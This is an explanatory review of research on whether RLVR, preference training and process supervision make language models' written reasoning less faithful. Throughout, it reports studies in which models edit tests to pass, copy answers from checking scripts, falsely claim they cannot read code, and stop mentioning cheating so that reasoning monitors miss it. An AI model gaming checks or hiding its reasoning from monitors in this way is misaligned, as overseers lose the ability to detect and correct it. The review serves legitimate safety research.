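Han, Lee and Do (2026) report in *RFEval* that adding RLVR can make a model's reasoning less faithful. They placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count the reasoning as faithful if it meets two conditions. First, both with and without the flawed argument, the reasoning and answer must support the same conclusion, or the model must openly justify changing its mind. Second, the flawed argument must change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

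They compared public versions of two model families. In MiMo-7B, the share of faithful outputs was 60.1% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and fell to 46.3% when RLVR followed. Applying RLVR directly to the base model barely changed the share, from 59.3% to 58.7%. In Olmo-3-7B, it was 61.4% after fine-tuning and 50.9% in the version that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

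These falls are weak evidence of more bypass. Across the models in the benchmark, most failures came from inconsistency after the flawed argument, often because the model dropped the error without comment and reached a different conclusion. It was less common for the argument to have no effect. A model that openly rejects the argument and returns to its original conclusion also fails the test, because neither conclusion has changed. RLVR may therefore lower the score partly by making models better at recovering from mistakes. Silent recovery is still a problem for readers, who see an argument for one answer followed by a different answer.

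The Olmo result may also reflect preference training, which comes between fine-tuning and RLVR in the public training sequence. Dhoot tested an OLMo-3 model after each stage by planting a wrong answer in the metadata of exam questions. Among responses that followed the planted answer, 43% left its influence out of the reasoning after fine-tuning. That share rose above 50% after preference training and did not change meaningfully after RLVR, though RLVR made the model slightly less likely to follow the planted answer.

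Evidence of a decline during training is less ambiguous for models that answer questions about images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that agreement between reasoning and answer often worsened during reinforcement learning, even on unaltered inputs and when the researchers varied the training data.

Training questions can also contain a shortcut that earns reward. Jia and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. They report that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the model's reasoning mentions such shortcuts less often than the model uses them. Xiong and colleagues included hints only in the tests, so training never rewarded following them.

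### Reconciling the long runs with bypass on small tasks

The conflict with the 40-task study is smaller than it first appears. Yu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only grading, and neither found a general increase in reliance on reasoning. Fu and colleagues' more positive conclusion comes from the count of causal chains, which rose because misleading remarks lost influence. In their data, the two measures diverge within the same run, so the choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues calculated CIR, so it is unknown whether it would also be low for their checkpoints.

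Experimental evidence also suggests that task difficulty matters. With the same training setup, Yu and colleagues saw CIR fall on many puzzles but rise on the hardest MATH problems. The puzzles and MATH problems also differ in subject, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is consistent with the theory that training favors reasoning more strongly when reasoning gives a larger gain in accuracy over direct answering.

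Difficulty seems to have the opposite effect on omission. Xiong and colleagues sorted maths problems by how often the distilled model solved them and trained it on each group for 400 steps. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 after medium ones and 0.21 after hard ones. In testing, monitorability was also lower on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones. The researchers conjecture that hard training problems produce too few successes to make the model's responses more uniform, and that a model facing a hard question may use a hint without explaining how. If the pattern holds more widely, harder tasks could make answers depend more on the reasoning while making the reasoning a less complete account of what influenced them.

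The starting model also matters. In Fu and colleagues' runs, training on the same data raised reliance sharply in the base version but not in the Instruct version. Yu and colleagues found that, on eight of the puzzles with the most bypass, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05 if the model had first imitated at least 64 worked solutions. If the starting model already produces useful steps, the reward can reinforce them. But the starting model can't explain why the two studies' main results differ, because both studies included the same instruction-tuned model.

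Training length is the least supported explanation. The puzzle models might have learned to use their reasoning if training had continued past 2,000 steps, but nobody tested this. The longer runs give little reason to expect it, because most of their gains came within the first few hundred steps. Allowing longer responses may not help either. When Xiong and colleagues doubled the response limit during maths training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose slightly but average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

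## Preference rewards on the final response

Requests such as a condolence letter or advice about changing jobs have no answer key, so developers train models on people's preferences instead. Like RLVR, a preference reward usually ignores the written reasoning, but it is based on approval rather than correctness. Several experiments show that this can make the reasoning disclose less. There is much less evidence on whether it makes answers depend less on the reasoning.

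### From pairwise choices to a reward

Raters usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. To turn these choices into scores, developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira and colleagues include in their analysis, links the scores to the choices:

probability that raters prefer *A* to *B* = σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))

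The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Trainers adjust the reward model until its probabilities best fit the raters' choices. Reinforcement learning then uses the model's scores in place of an answer key, so any bias in the choices ends up in the scores. If raters pick the response that agrees with the user 73% of the time when the two are otherwise equally good, agreement adds about one point to a response's score.

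Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Let *w* be the response that raters chose and *l* the one they rejected. Let *p* be the probability that the model now gives a response and *p*<sub>0</sub> the probability it gave before training. Slightly rearranged, the loss in *Breaking the Chain* (2026) is:

loss = −log σ(β × log [*p*(*w*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*w*)] − β × log [*p*(*l*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*l*)])

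This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different score. A response now scores β times the logarithm of how much more likely it has become. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) call this score the implicit reward in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. If β is 0.1 and the chosen response has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, their scores are +0.069 and −0.069, and the formula gives the raters' choice a probability of 53.5%, up from 50% at the start. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a model trained with DPO can learn anything that distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones.

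### When the reward model reads the reasoning

The effect of DPO depends on whether the preference pairs include the written reasoning. If they do, the log-probability of each response splits into a reasoning term and an answer term, as in the policy gradient, so the update changes the reasoning even if the raters never read it. If the pairs contain only final responses, DPO trains the model to write the preferred response straight after the question, without reasoning first. In reinforcement learning with a reward model, the language model normally writes its reasoning before each scored response, and the update reinforces both.

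When raters or a reward model do read the reasoning, they can reward it for looking right, but they can't see whether it reflects what produced the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks where this matters. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B solved algebra problems with a "math book" in the prompt that contained the solution, which it was told not to use. In the second, it chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. A reward model scored correct algebra answers lower if the reasoning admitted using the book, so the highest-scoring response was to use the book without mentioning it.

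For each question, the researchers sampled ten responses and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. They trained with DPO on these pairs, then counted unfaithful responses. They considered a response unfaithful if its reasoning did not acknowledge the cue and its answer was correct (or stereotypical) only when the cue was in the prompt. They tested both each model's single most likely response and the majority answer among 16 samples.

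| Model | Algebra, single response | Algebra, majority of 16 | Pronouns, single response | Pronouns, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| DPO with an 8B Llama reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO with a 27B Gemma reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

The rate rose in six of the eight comparisons, but on the pronoun task the direction depended on the reward model. Much of the omission was already present before DPO. The untrained model's accuracy on the algebra problems was 18.1 points higher with the solution in the prompt, yet its rate of acknowledging the book was only 1.6 points higher. Some of the later increase may come from the model using the cue more often, rather than mentioning it less. These results concern omission and don't show whether the cue affected the answers directly or through the written reasoning.

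Ferreira and colleagues also tried telling the reward model when a response had relied on the cue. They reran each question without the cue, and if the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used it, so omitting this no longer protected the score. This lowered the unfaithful rate in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO. With the Gemma reward model, the best version for each task cut the majority-vote rate from 25.0% to 7.5% on pronouns, but only from 33.9% to 32.5% on algebra.

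### When a penalty on the output spreads to the reasoning

Rewards on the final response can change a model's reasoning even when the reasoning is hidden from whatever scores the response. DeepSeek took this precaution with the preference model for DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's researchers suggested training only against monitors that cannot see the reasoning. But in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026), Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that when they penalised something in a model's final output, it often disappeared from the reasoning too. They call this feedback spillover and identify two mechanisms.

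The first is shared weights. The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so training it to avoid a remark in one can make the remark rarer in both. The second is that later tokens depend on earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always earns 1 for a right answer and loses 1 if its output mentions reading the answer from a file. The output mentions the file 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The average rewards are then 0.4 and 0.9, so training favours reasoning that doesn't mention the file, even though no scorer has read the reasoning.

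Each mechanism has its own mitigation. To deal with shared weights, the researchers used one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, an arrangement that they call "mind and face" and credit to Daniel Kokotajlo. To deal with the dependence between tokens, they changed the policy gradient so that the output penalty no longer affects the reasoning term. With *R*<sub>task</sub> as the reward for the task, *R*<sub>out</sub> as the (negative) reward from the output penalty, and the baseline left out, the two updates are:

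- ordinary update = (*R*<sub>task</sub> + *R*<sub>out</sub>) × [∇log *p*(*t* | *q*) + ∇log *p*(*y* | *q*, *t*)]
- targeted update = *R*<sub>task</sub> × ∇log *p*(*t* | *q*) + (*R*<sub>task</sub> + *R*<sub>out</sub>) × ∇log *p*(*y* | *q*, *t*)

In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1, and training would have no reason to prefer silence.

The researchers tested all this in three settings, averaging ten runs for each result:

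| Task and model | What they penalised in the output | What happened to the reasoning | Effect of both mitigations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle in a computer terminal, where the model can get the right answer reliably only by reading it from the checking script (Qwen3-8B) | Mentioning the script, or reading its code | It mentioned reading the answer less often, while the model still nearly always submitted that answer | Removed the spillover and kept the reward high |
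| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (Qwen-14B) | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Brought most of it back at the same reward |
| Questions with a randomised "correct" answer that only a hint reveals (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning the hint | It mentioned the hint much less often, while the model still took the answer from it | Kept the mentions, but the reward fell almost to zero |

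Unlike the other two tasks, the polynomial task isn't evidence of hidden behaviour. In comments on *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, a post about the paper, a reader pointed out that the penalised behaviour was writing the expanded derivative, and that the model had actually stopped doing it. One of the researchers agreed that this was not obfuscation. The result still shows that a penalty on the output can change how a model works through a problem.

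The group's earlier write-up, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT (research note)*, describes the terminal task in more detail, using Qwen3-4B. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the model wrote instead that the verifier was expecting the answer 22, which a reader would still understand. A penalty from a judge model had a more serious effect. Early in training, the model openly discussed the answer in the script in its reasoning. Later, it worked through the puzzle again without mentioning the script, and often claimed in its output that it couldn't read the code, in the same turn that it read it.

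The judge's penalty lowered the model's pass rate from 93.8% to 82.6%, though this gap may shrink with more training. In one run four times as long, the pass rate reached 87%, while the judge's score for mentions in the reasoning fell to 0.05. The two-model mitigation, which nobody had yet tried to optimise, made training runs 30% longer.

Spillover is concealment when leaving something out of the reasoning leads to outputs that score better, because training has then rewarded leaving it out, even though the scorer never saw the reasoning. If the gap is only a side effect of shared weights, it is plain omission. Neither proves bypass, because the researchers did not alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. A model that writes "the verifier expects 22" may well be copying its answer from that sentence.

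The penalties in these experiments were also simpler than a typical preference reward. A reward model that gives lower scores to certain admissions would apply the same kind of pressure, but many other things would affect the score too. One commenter on the research note expected less spillover in models that distinguish more strongly between their reasoning and their final response, and suspected that a model as small as Qwen3-4B barely does so. The model could succeed at the tasks without writing down the penalised information. The researchers say their results don't contradict earlier findings that models have trouble hiding reasoning they need to write out.

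### Reliance on reasoning in Mistral-7B

To find out whether preference training causes bypass, researchers need to test the same model's reliance on its reasoning before and after. Fu and colleagues compared three public versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version that then went through DPO. They used their tests with random reasoning and misleading remarks on six maths and logic tasks, with four worked examples in every prompt. The effects are average shares of the largest possible fall in accuracy:

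| Version | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of misleading remark | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 32.4% | 39.4% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 30.1% | 19.7% | 27.5% |

On four of the six tasks, neither change significantly affected the DPO version's accuracy. Fu and colleagues conclude that DPO made the model less susceptible to irrelevant cues but also weakened the link between its reasoning and its answers.

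The low accuracies undermine both conclusions. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports what appear to be the same runs in more detail. The fine-tuned version solved only 15 of 500 addition problems and got all 15 wrong when the misleading remark was added, which counts as an effect of 100%. The DPO version solved none, so the remark couldn't lower its score and the effect counts as zero. This one task accounts for almost 17 points of the 19.7-point drop in the remark's average effect.

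The effect of random reasoning declines after DPO only because of multiplication, where the DPO version solved five of 500 problems. Without the two arithmetic tasks, the average effect rises from about 26% after fine-tuning to 30% after DPO, still below the base model's 35%. Preference training made almost no difference on GSM8K, the one task where these models could both use reasoning and often succeed. All three versions solved at least 32% of the problems there, and random reasoning removed 98%, 97% and 96% of their accuracy.

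The finding that neither the reasoning nor the instructions affected answers on four tasks is also doubtful. One of these tasks is ProofWriter, a logic test in which the model chooses between true, false and unknown. The DPO version scored 31%, about what guessing would give, so altering its reasoning could have changed many answers without lowering its accuracy. When Bao and colleagues gave it correct reasoning, its accuracy rose to 54.8%, so its answers did depend on the reasoning. In the 2024 paper's broader tests, which include correct reasoning and reworded instructions, only one of the six tasks shows no effect from either the reasoning or the instructions.

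The 2025 paper also gives two different figures for the average effect of reasoning after DPO, 0.138 in its text and 30.1% in its table. The 0.138 figure matches the 2024 paper, which averaged the raw changes in accuracy from random and correct reasoning without dividing by the largest possible change. On that scale, the effect fell from 0.204 in the base model to 0.179 after fine-tuning and 0.138 after DPO. Raw changes tend to shrink when a model gets fewer answers right, so this steeper decline isn't stronger evidence of bypass. Both sets of figures come from a single model family with one training run per stage.

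A direct comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning doesn't settle the question. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. At 14 billion parameters, the two methods reached similar accuracy (74.0% with DPO and 75.5% with GRPO), but a judge model rated the reasoning 0.576 after DPO and 0.748 after GRPO. These ratings measure how coherent and correct the reasoning was, which doesn't show whether the model used it to reach its answer. The study also didn't alter the reasoning or test the models before training.

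### Agreement with the user before and after training

Raters may reward agreement, so a user's stated opinion is a natural cue for studying preference training. Researchers have measured how this training changes a model's agreement with users, but rarely whether the opinion affects the answer through the written reasoning or directly.

Blank and colleagues asked models factual questions, then pushed back on their correct answers with replies such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR. The researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the preference data, but traced most of the increase to pairs in which the chosen response always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often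 as the smaller one. Training on these pairs produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels brought it down to 0.6%.

In Tülu-3-8B, whose developers drew the responses from a wider pool of models, agreement fell slightly after DPO. But DPO looks much worse on a different measure. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise documents and compared how often they reported a claim as written when they agreed with it and when they didn't. For Tülu-3-8B, the gap grew from 6.3 percentage points after fine-tuning to 26.1 after DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the share of summaries on safety-related topics that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. As with the swapped labels, the effect depended heavily on which responses the preference pairs favoured. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs in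 their own training run to favour accurate summaries, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

"Faithfulness" in that study means accuracy to a source document, so the growing gap doesn't show that the models stopped using their reasoning. It is also unclear whether written reasoning protects a model from such influences. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models agreed with a biased prompt less often when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly. But Zahraei and colleagues found that asking Llama-3.1-70B to reason first widened its gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

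Omission is common with this kind of cue. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, the text rarely contained an explicit correction, even when a model's internal activity shifted away from the biased answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models followed hints appealing to the user's opinion 45.5% of the time and acknowledged them in only 43.6% of cases. Neither result comes from comparing models before and after preference training, so neither shows that the training caused the omission.

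Dhoot's tests of OLMo-3 do make that comparison, and omission became more common after preference training. The written text can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations from all 18 models it tested made their behaviour easier to predict. An explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well while leaving out an improper hint.

The evidence on bypass is therefore thin. Of these studies, only the Mistral comparison tested whether altering the reasoning changed the answer, both before and after preference training. Its clearest result is that the model's reliance on its reasoning stayed almost the same on GSM8K. OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 would allow a better test because their developers have released a checkpoint from each training stage. Researchers could run a mediation analysis with a user's opinion as the hint, and measure how much of the hint's effect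 on the answer passes through the reasoning before and after DPO.

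## Process supervision and other scores on the written steps

Process supervision scores the written reasoning itself, whereas answer-only grading and preference rewards shape it indirectly, through the responses that follow it. The effect depends largely on what the score measures. Some scores have made models' reasoning more accurate, while others have taught models to stop mentioning misbehaviour that they continued.

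### Correct, supported or candid

Suppose a model reads an article about a factory with 400 workers that plans to cut a quarter of its jobs, and has to say how many people will lose their jobs. Three kinds of grader could score its reasoning, and each would object to a different sentence:

| Score | What the grader checks | A sentence that loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | Whether the step is right | "A quarter of 400 is 80" |
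| Source support | Whether the article backs the step | "The factory makes tyres" |
| Admission penalty | Whether the step reveals unwanted behaviour | "I'll copy the number from the answer file" |

The factory may make tyres, but the article doesn't mention it. The sentence about the answer file may accurately describe what the model is about to do, and it loses points for that reason. Papers often use "faithfulness" to mean source support, or accuracy to a document.

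A model can fix a wrong sum by correcting its written steps, because the error is in the text, but it can also delete an admission of a fault elsewhere without fixing that fault.

With any of the three scores, training can target specific parts of the reasoning. In the notation of Pan and colleagues, a step-level reward *R*<sub>k</sub> arrives at the end of each step *k*, and training maximises the average of *R*<sub>1</sub> + … + *R*<sub>K</sub> over the model's responses. Training can then penalise a wrong fourth step without penalising the three before it. But because the rewards are added together, a model can also raise its score by writing more steps that are easy to get right.

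### Step grading in maths

Early work on step grading aimed to improve maths performance rather than to make reasoning more revealing. In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, using GSM8K. The two gave similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on final answers needed less labelling. But getting the steps right required either step labels or a learned reward model whose scores imitated them. Compared with the best earlier system, theirs reduced the rate of wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the rate of faulty reasoning among solutions with right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

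In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI moved to the harder MATH problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is right. A solution's score was the product of those probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25. For each of 500 test problems, the researchers sampled 1,860 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. That solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when they chose using a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% when they took the most common answer.

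Neither study tested whether the model used its steps to reach the answer. In the OpenAI study, the grader only chose among finished solutions, so it could not have affected how the model produced them. DeepMind's training did change the model, but the researchers checked only whether the steps were correct, not whether changing them would change the answer. A model that recalled an answer and then wrote a correct derivation would have received full marks in both studies.

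That gap often does little harm in maths, because a valid derivation proves its conclusion however the model got there. The gap matters more when the reader wants to know why a model rejected a loan application, or how it would decide the next one.

### Rewarding steps that the source supports

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, applied step scores to small models that answer questions about a passage. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Before the researchers trained it, the passage supported the model's answer 67.4% of the time, but supported every sentence of its reasoning in only 6% of responses. Many of the reasoning sentences had little to do with the answer, so the researchers used an ablation test to identify the most important ones. The passage supported all of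 these in 39.1% of responses.

To test whether unsupported steps behind a right answer are harmless, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such steps. The distilled model gave an unsupported answer to 59.5% of them, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are inflated because the researchers started with five candidate questions for each case and kept the one that produced the most errors. The results still suggest that the model had misread the passage, not just worded a step badly. They don't show that the unsupported step affected the original answer, which was right despite it.

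The training method, FaithRL, combines two signals. The first is a score for the written reasoning. When the final answer is right, a checking model gives each sentence +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not. When the answer is wrong, every token gets −1. The second signal comes from resampling. The trainers cut the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and have the model continue from the text before it. If the original response earns *R* and the new one *R*′, the shared opening in effect receives the average, (*R* + *R*′)/2, the new ending gets an extra (*R*′ − *R*)/2, and the old ending loses the same amount. With rewards of 0.2 for the original and 1.0 for the new response, the opening receives 0.6, the new ending 0.4 more, and the old ending 0.4 less. Comparing two continuations of the same text helps identify where the reasoning went wrong.

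Models gamed the step score by writing supported sentences that added nothing, such as restatements of earlier ones. For example, a response with three supported sentences and one unsupported sentence averages 0.5, and adding six restatements of supported sentences would raise that to 0.8. Nie and colleagues therefore match each sentence to the most similar one before it. If the two have nearly the same meaning, the later sentence loses 0.2 for each time the reasoning has restated the earlier one, including this time, so the fifth restatement scores zero. A separate penalty covers repeated phrases.

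These are averages over five sets of questions. Accuracy is an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Model | Training | Answers that the passage supports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, 1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| | Answer-only grading | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| | FaithRL without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |
| | FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
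| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| | Answer-only grading | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| | FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

FaithRL did best on both measures for both models, but much of the gain came from resampling. Without it, training with the explicit scores barely improved how well the distilled model's answers were supported, and answer-only grading did much better. The reasoning also improved, with the share of unsupported sentences in correct NewsQA responses falling from 21.0% to 7.5% for the distilled model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

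Nie and colleagues also report that answer-only grading made unsupported steps more common in reasoning that led to right answers. This is plausible because rewarding a right answer also reinforces any misreadings before it. But the evidence is thin, consisting of one training curve for the distilled model on NewsQA. The curve tracks the share of responses in which every sentence has support, which falls as reasoning gets longer even if the sentences are no worse. If each sentence has a 90% chance of support, a five-sentence text is fully supported 59% of the time and a forty-sentence text 1.5% of the time. Length did differ between the methods. With Qwen3-1.7B, FaithRL's training generated about one eighth as many tokens as answer-only training. Per-sentence rates would show whether the sentences themselves got worse, but Nie and colleagues compare those rates only between FaithRL and the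 untrained models.

The follow-up questions also complicate the claim, because answer-only grading did better on them than no training, though worse than step scoring. On these NewsQA questions, built from the models' own misreadings, answer-only grading raised the share of supported answers from 40.5% to 52.9% for the distilled model and from 52.3% to 62.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. FaithRL, which scores the steps, reached 65.5% and 68.1%.

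### Penalising admissions of cheating

An admission penalty looks attractive because models that cheat often reveal it in their written reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) measured how much access to that reasoning helps a monitor detect cheating. While an advanced reasoning model was being trained, two ways of cheating on coding tasks spread to nearly every training environment. A monitor built on GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it read the model's reasoning along with its actions, and 60% when it had only the actions and outputs.

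The researchers then trained a less advanced model on tasks that required making a set of software tests pass. They told the model not to edit the tests but did not block it from doing so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the model had left them but failed the originals. Under the ordinary reward, cheating rose steadily. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every instance.

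Next, they rewarded a solution only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. The penalised model cheated less than the unpenalised one and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now detected almost none of this cheating, which is concealment as defined earlier.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a penalty can help at first and fail later. Suppose that honest attempts pass the tests 40% of the time and cheating always passes. Half the model's attempts are honest, 47.5% are cheating that it admits, and 2.5% are cheating that it doesn't mention. The monitor catches every admission and nothing else. In each round, training keeps the rewarded attempts and has the model imitate them:

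| Round | Honest attempts | Admitted cheating | Unmentioned cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 2 | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| 4 | 34% | 0% | 66% |

After one round, cheating has dropped from 50% to 11%, so the penalty seems to work. But cheating that the written reasoning doesn't mention still earns more reward than honest work, so it keeps becoming more common. By the fourth round, there is more cheating than at the start, and the monitor detects none of it. The outcome is worse in this example than in the experiment, where the penalised model never cheated more than the unpenalised one. The example leaves out that honest coding also improves with practice, which narrows the advantage of cheating.

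OpenAI's results showed a similar shift partway through training. Baker and colleagues used the monitor as a filter, sampling up to 32 attempts at a task until one passed. Early in training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one without cheating more. From about a quarter of the way through, the cheating that got past the filter rose quickly for the penalised model but stayed low for the unpenalised one. By midway, though, the filter often rejected all 32 of the unpenalised model's attempts.

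A developer could in principle stop training at the turning point and keep the gains. But the researchers could locate that point only because they had built tasks on which they could detect cheating without reading the reasoning. Ordinary training often has no such check, so fewer alarms from a monitor could mean either that the model cheats less or that it has stopped revealing its cheating in its reasoning.

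The monitor was easy to evade because it did not see the model's actions, which would have revealed the edited tests, and because the cheating was simple enough to need little written planning. Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder to carry out without open reasoning, though they also expect models to get better at it. They did not change the reasoning to see whether the model's actions changed too, so the experiment shows that the model concealed its cheating but not that it bypassed its written reasoning. The model may still have used that reasoning for everything except the decision to cheat.

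### Accidental penalties at Google and Anthropic

Developers can apply this pressure without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Over its course, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

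If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first group and 80 of the second, a fall of only about 10%, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. Hacking words fell by more than half, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention, or used milder terms for them. A reader who used these words to measure hacking would have concluded that it had fallen just as much.

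Google also had a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, a comparison rarely available after an accident. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline in the other. The effect was milder than in OpenAI's experiment, since Google's model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. Google's grader was not a dedicated detector of admissions, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to say which difference explains the milder effect.

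Anthropic's accident was larger, but its effects are less clear. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the reward code included preference models. Anthropic had trained two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the same error in place.

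The 8% figure measures how often the scorer had access to the reasoning, not how often the reasoning lowered the score. A program that searches a response for the right number might give the same score with or without the reasoning, whereas a preference model could easily mark down an unflattering remark. Anthropic says that the error would have applied some supervision to the reasoning and that it doesn't know whether this had a significant effect. It considers it plausible that the error had some impact on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason out of view. It has not reported a comparison run like Google's.

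One of Anthropic's tests is partly reassuring. Replacing the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance, so the model was not relying on a private code in the wording. The test doesn't check for omissions, because a paraphrase also lacks whatever the original left out. Anthropic also argues that if the reasoning doesn't legibly include a piece of information, the model probably isn't gaining much from thinking about it step by step. That is reasonable for long calculations, but the thyroid diagnoses described earlier are a reason not to apply it more widely. In those cases, the patient's sex shaped the answer through text that never gave it as a reason.

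Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an outside critique by an AI safety organisation, lists two more such cases at the company. A separate error during the training of Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Graders could also see the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because the company had not decided whether to prevent this. According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the reasoning of its later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been exposed in at least 2.7% of episodes, and described new controls meant to bring this below 0.1%.

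Redwood Research argues that a check of 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance of 100 samples containing no affected episode is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.02%, which supports this claim. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the rarer error. To catch that one, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a sample of responses and checks whether the reward changes.

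The critique does not attribute most of the difference it reports between companies to these accidents. One contributor guesses that Anthropic's models write out noticeably less of their thinking than OpenAI's, mainly because pressure on outputs spills over into the reasoning. The contributor also guesses that such training mostly makes a model less likely to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write, and does little to improve its ability to think without writing. If so, monitors' ability to catch misbehaviour would decline most when the misbehaviour is easy and least when it takes long planning.

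### When a score on the steps changes more than the text

Before these results, researchers generally regarded process supervision as the safer design. Baker and colleagues cite the research organisation Ought, which called it "safety by construction", and agree that answer-only grading can reward right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The argument for process supervision still holds when the score measures whether steps are correct or supported by the source. The maths studies and FaithRL all produced reasoning with fewer faults and answers that were at least as accurate. A reader can check these qualities without assuming that the written steps show all of the model's reasoning.

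In the toy model, scores of this kind also favour the reasoning route if they make the steps more useful. FaithRL's developers didn't test this. They used ablation to decide which sentences to check, not to compare how much the answers depended on the reasoning before and after training.

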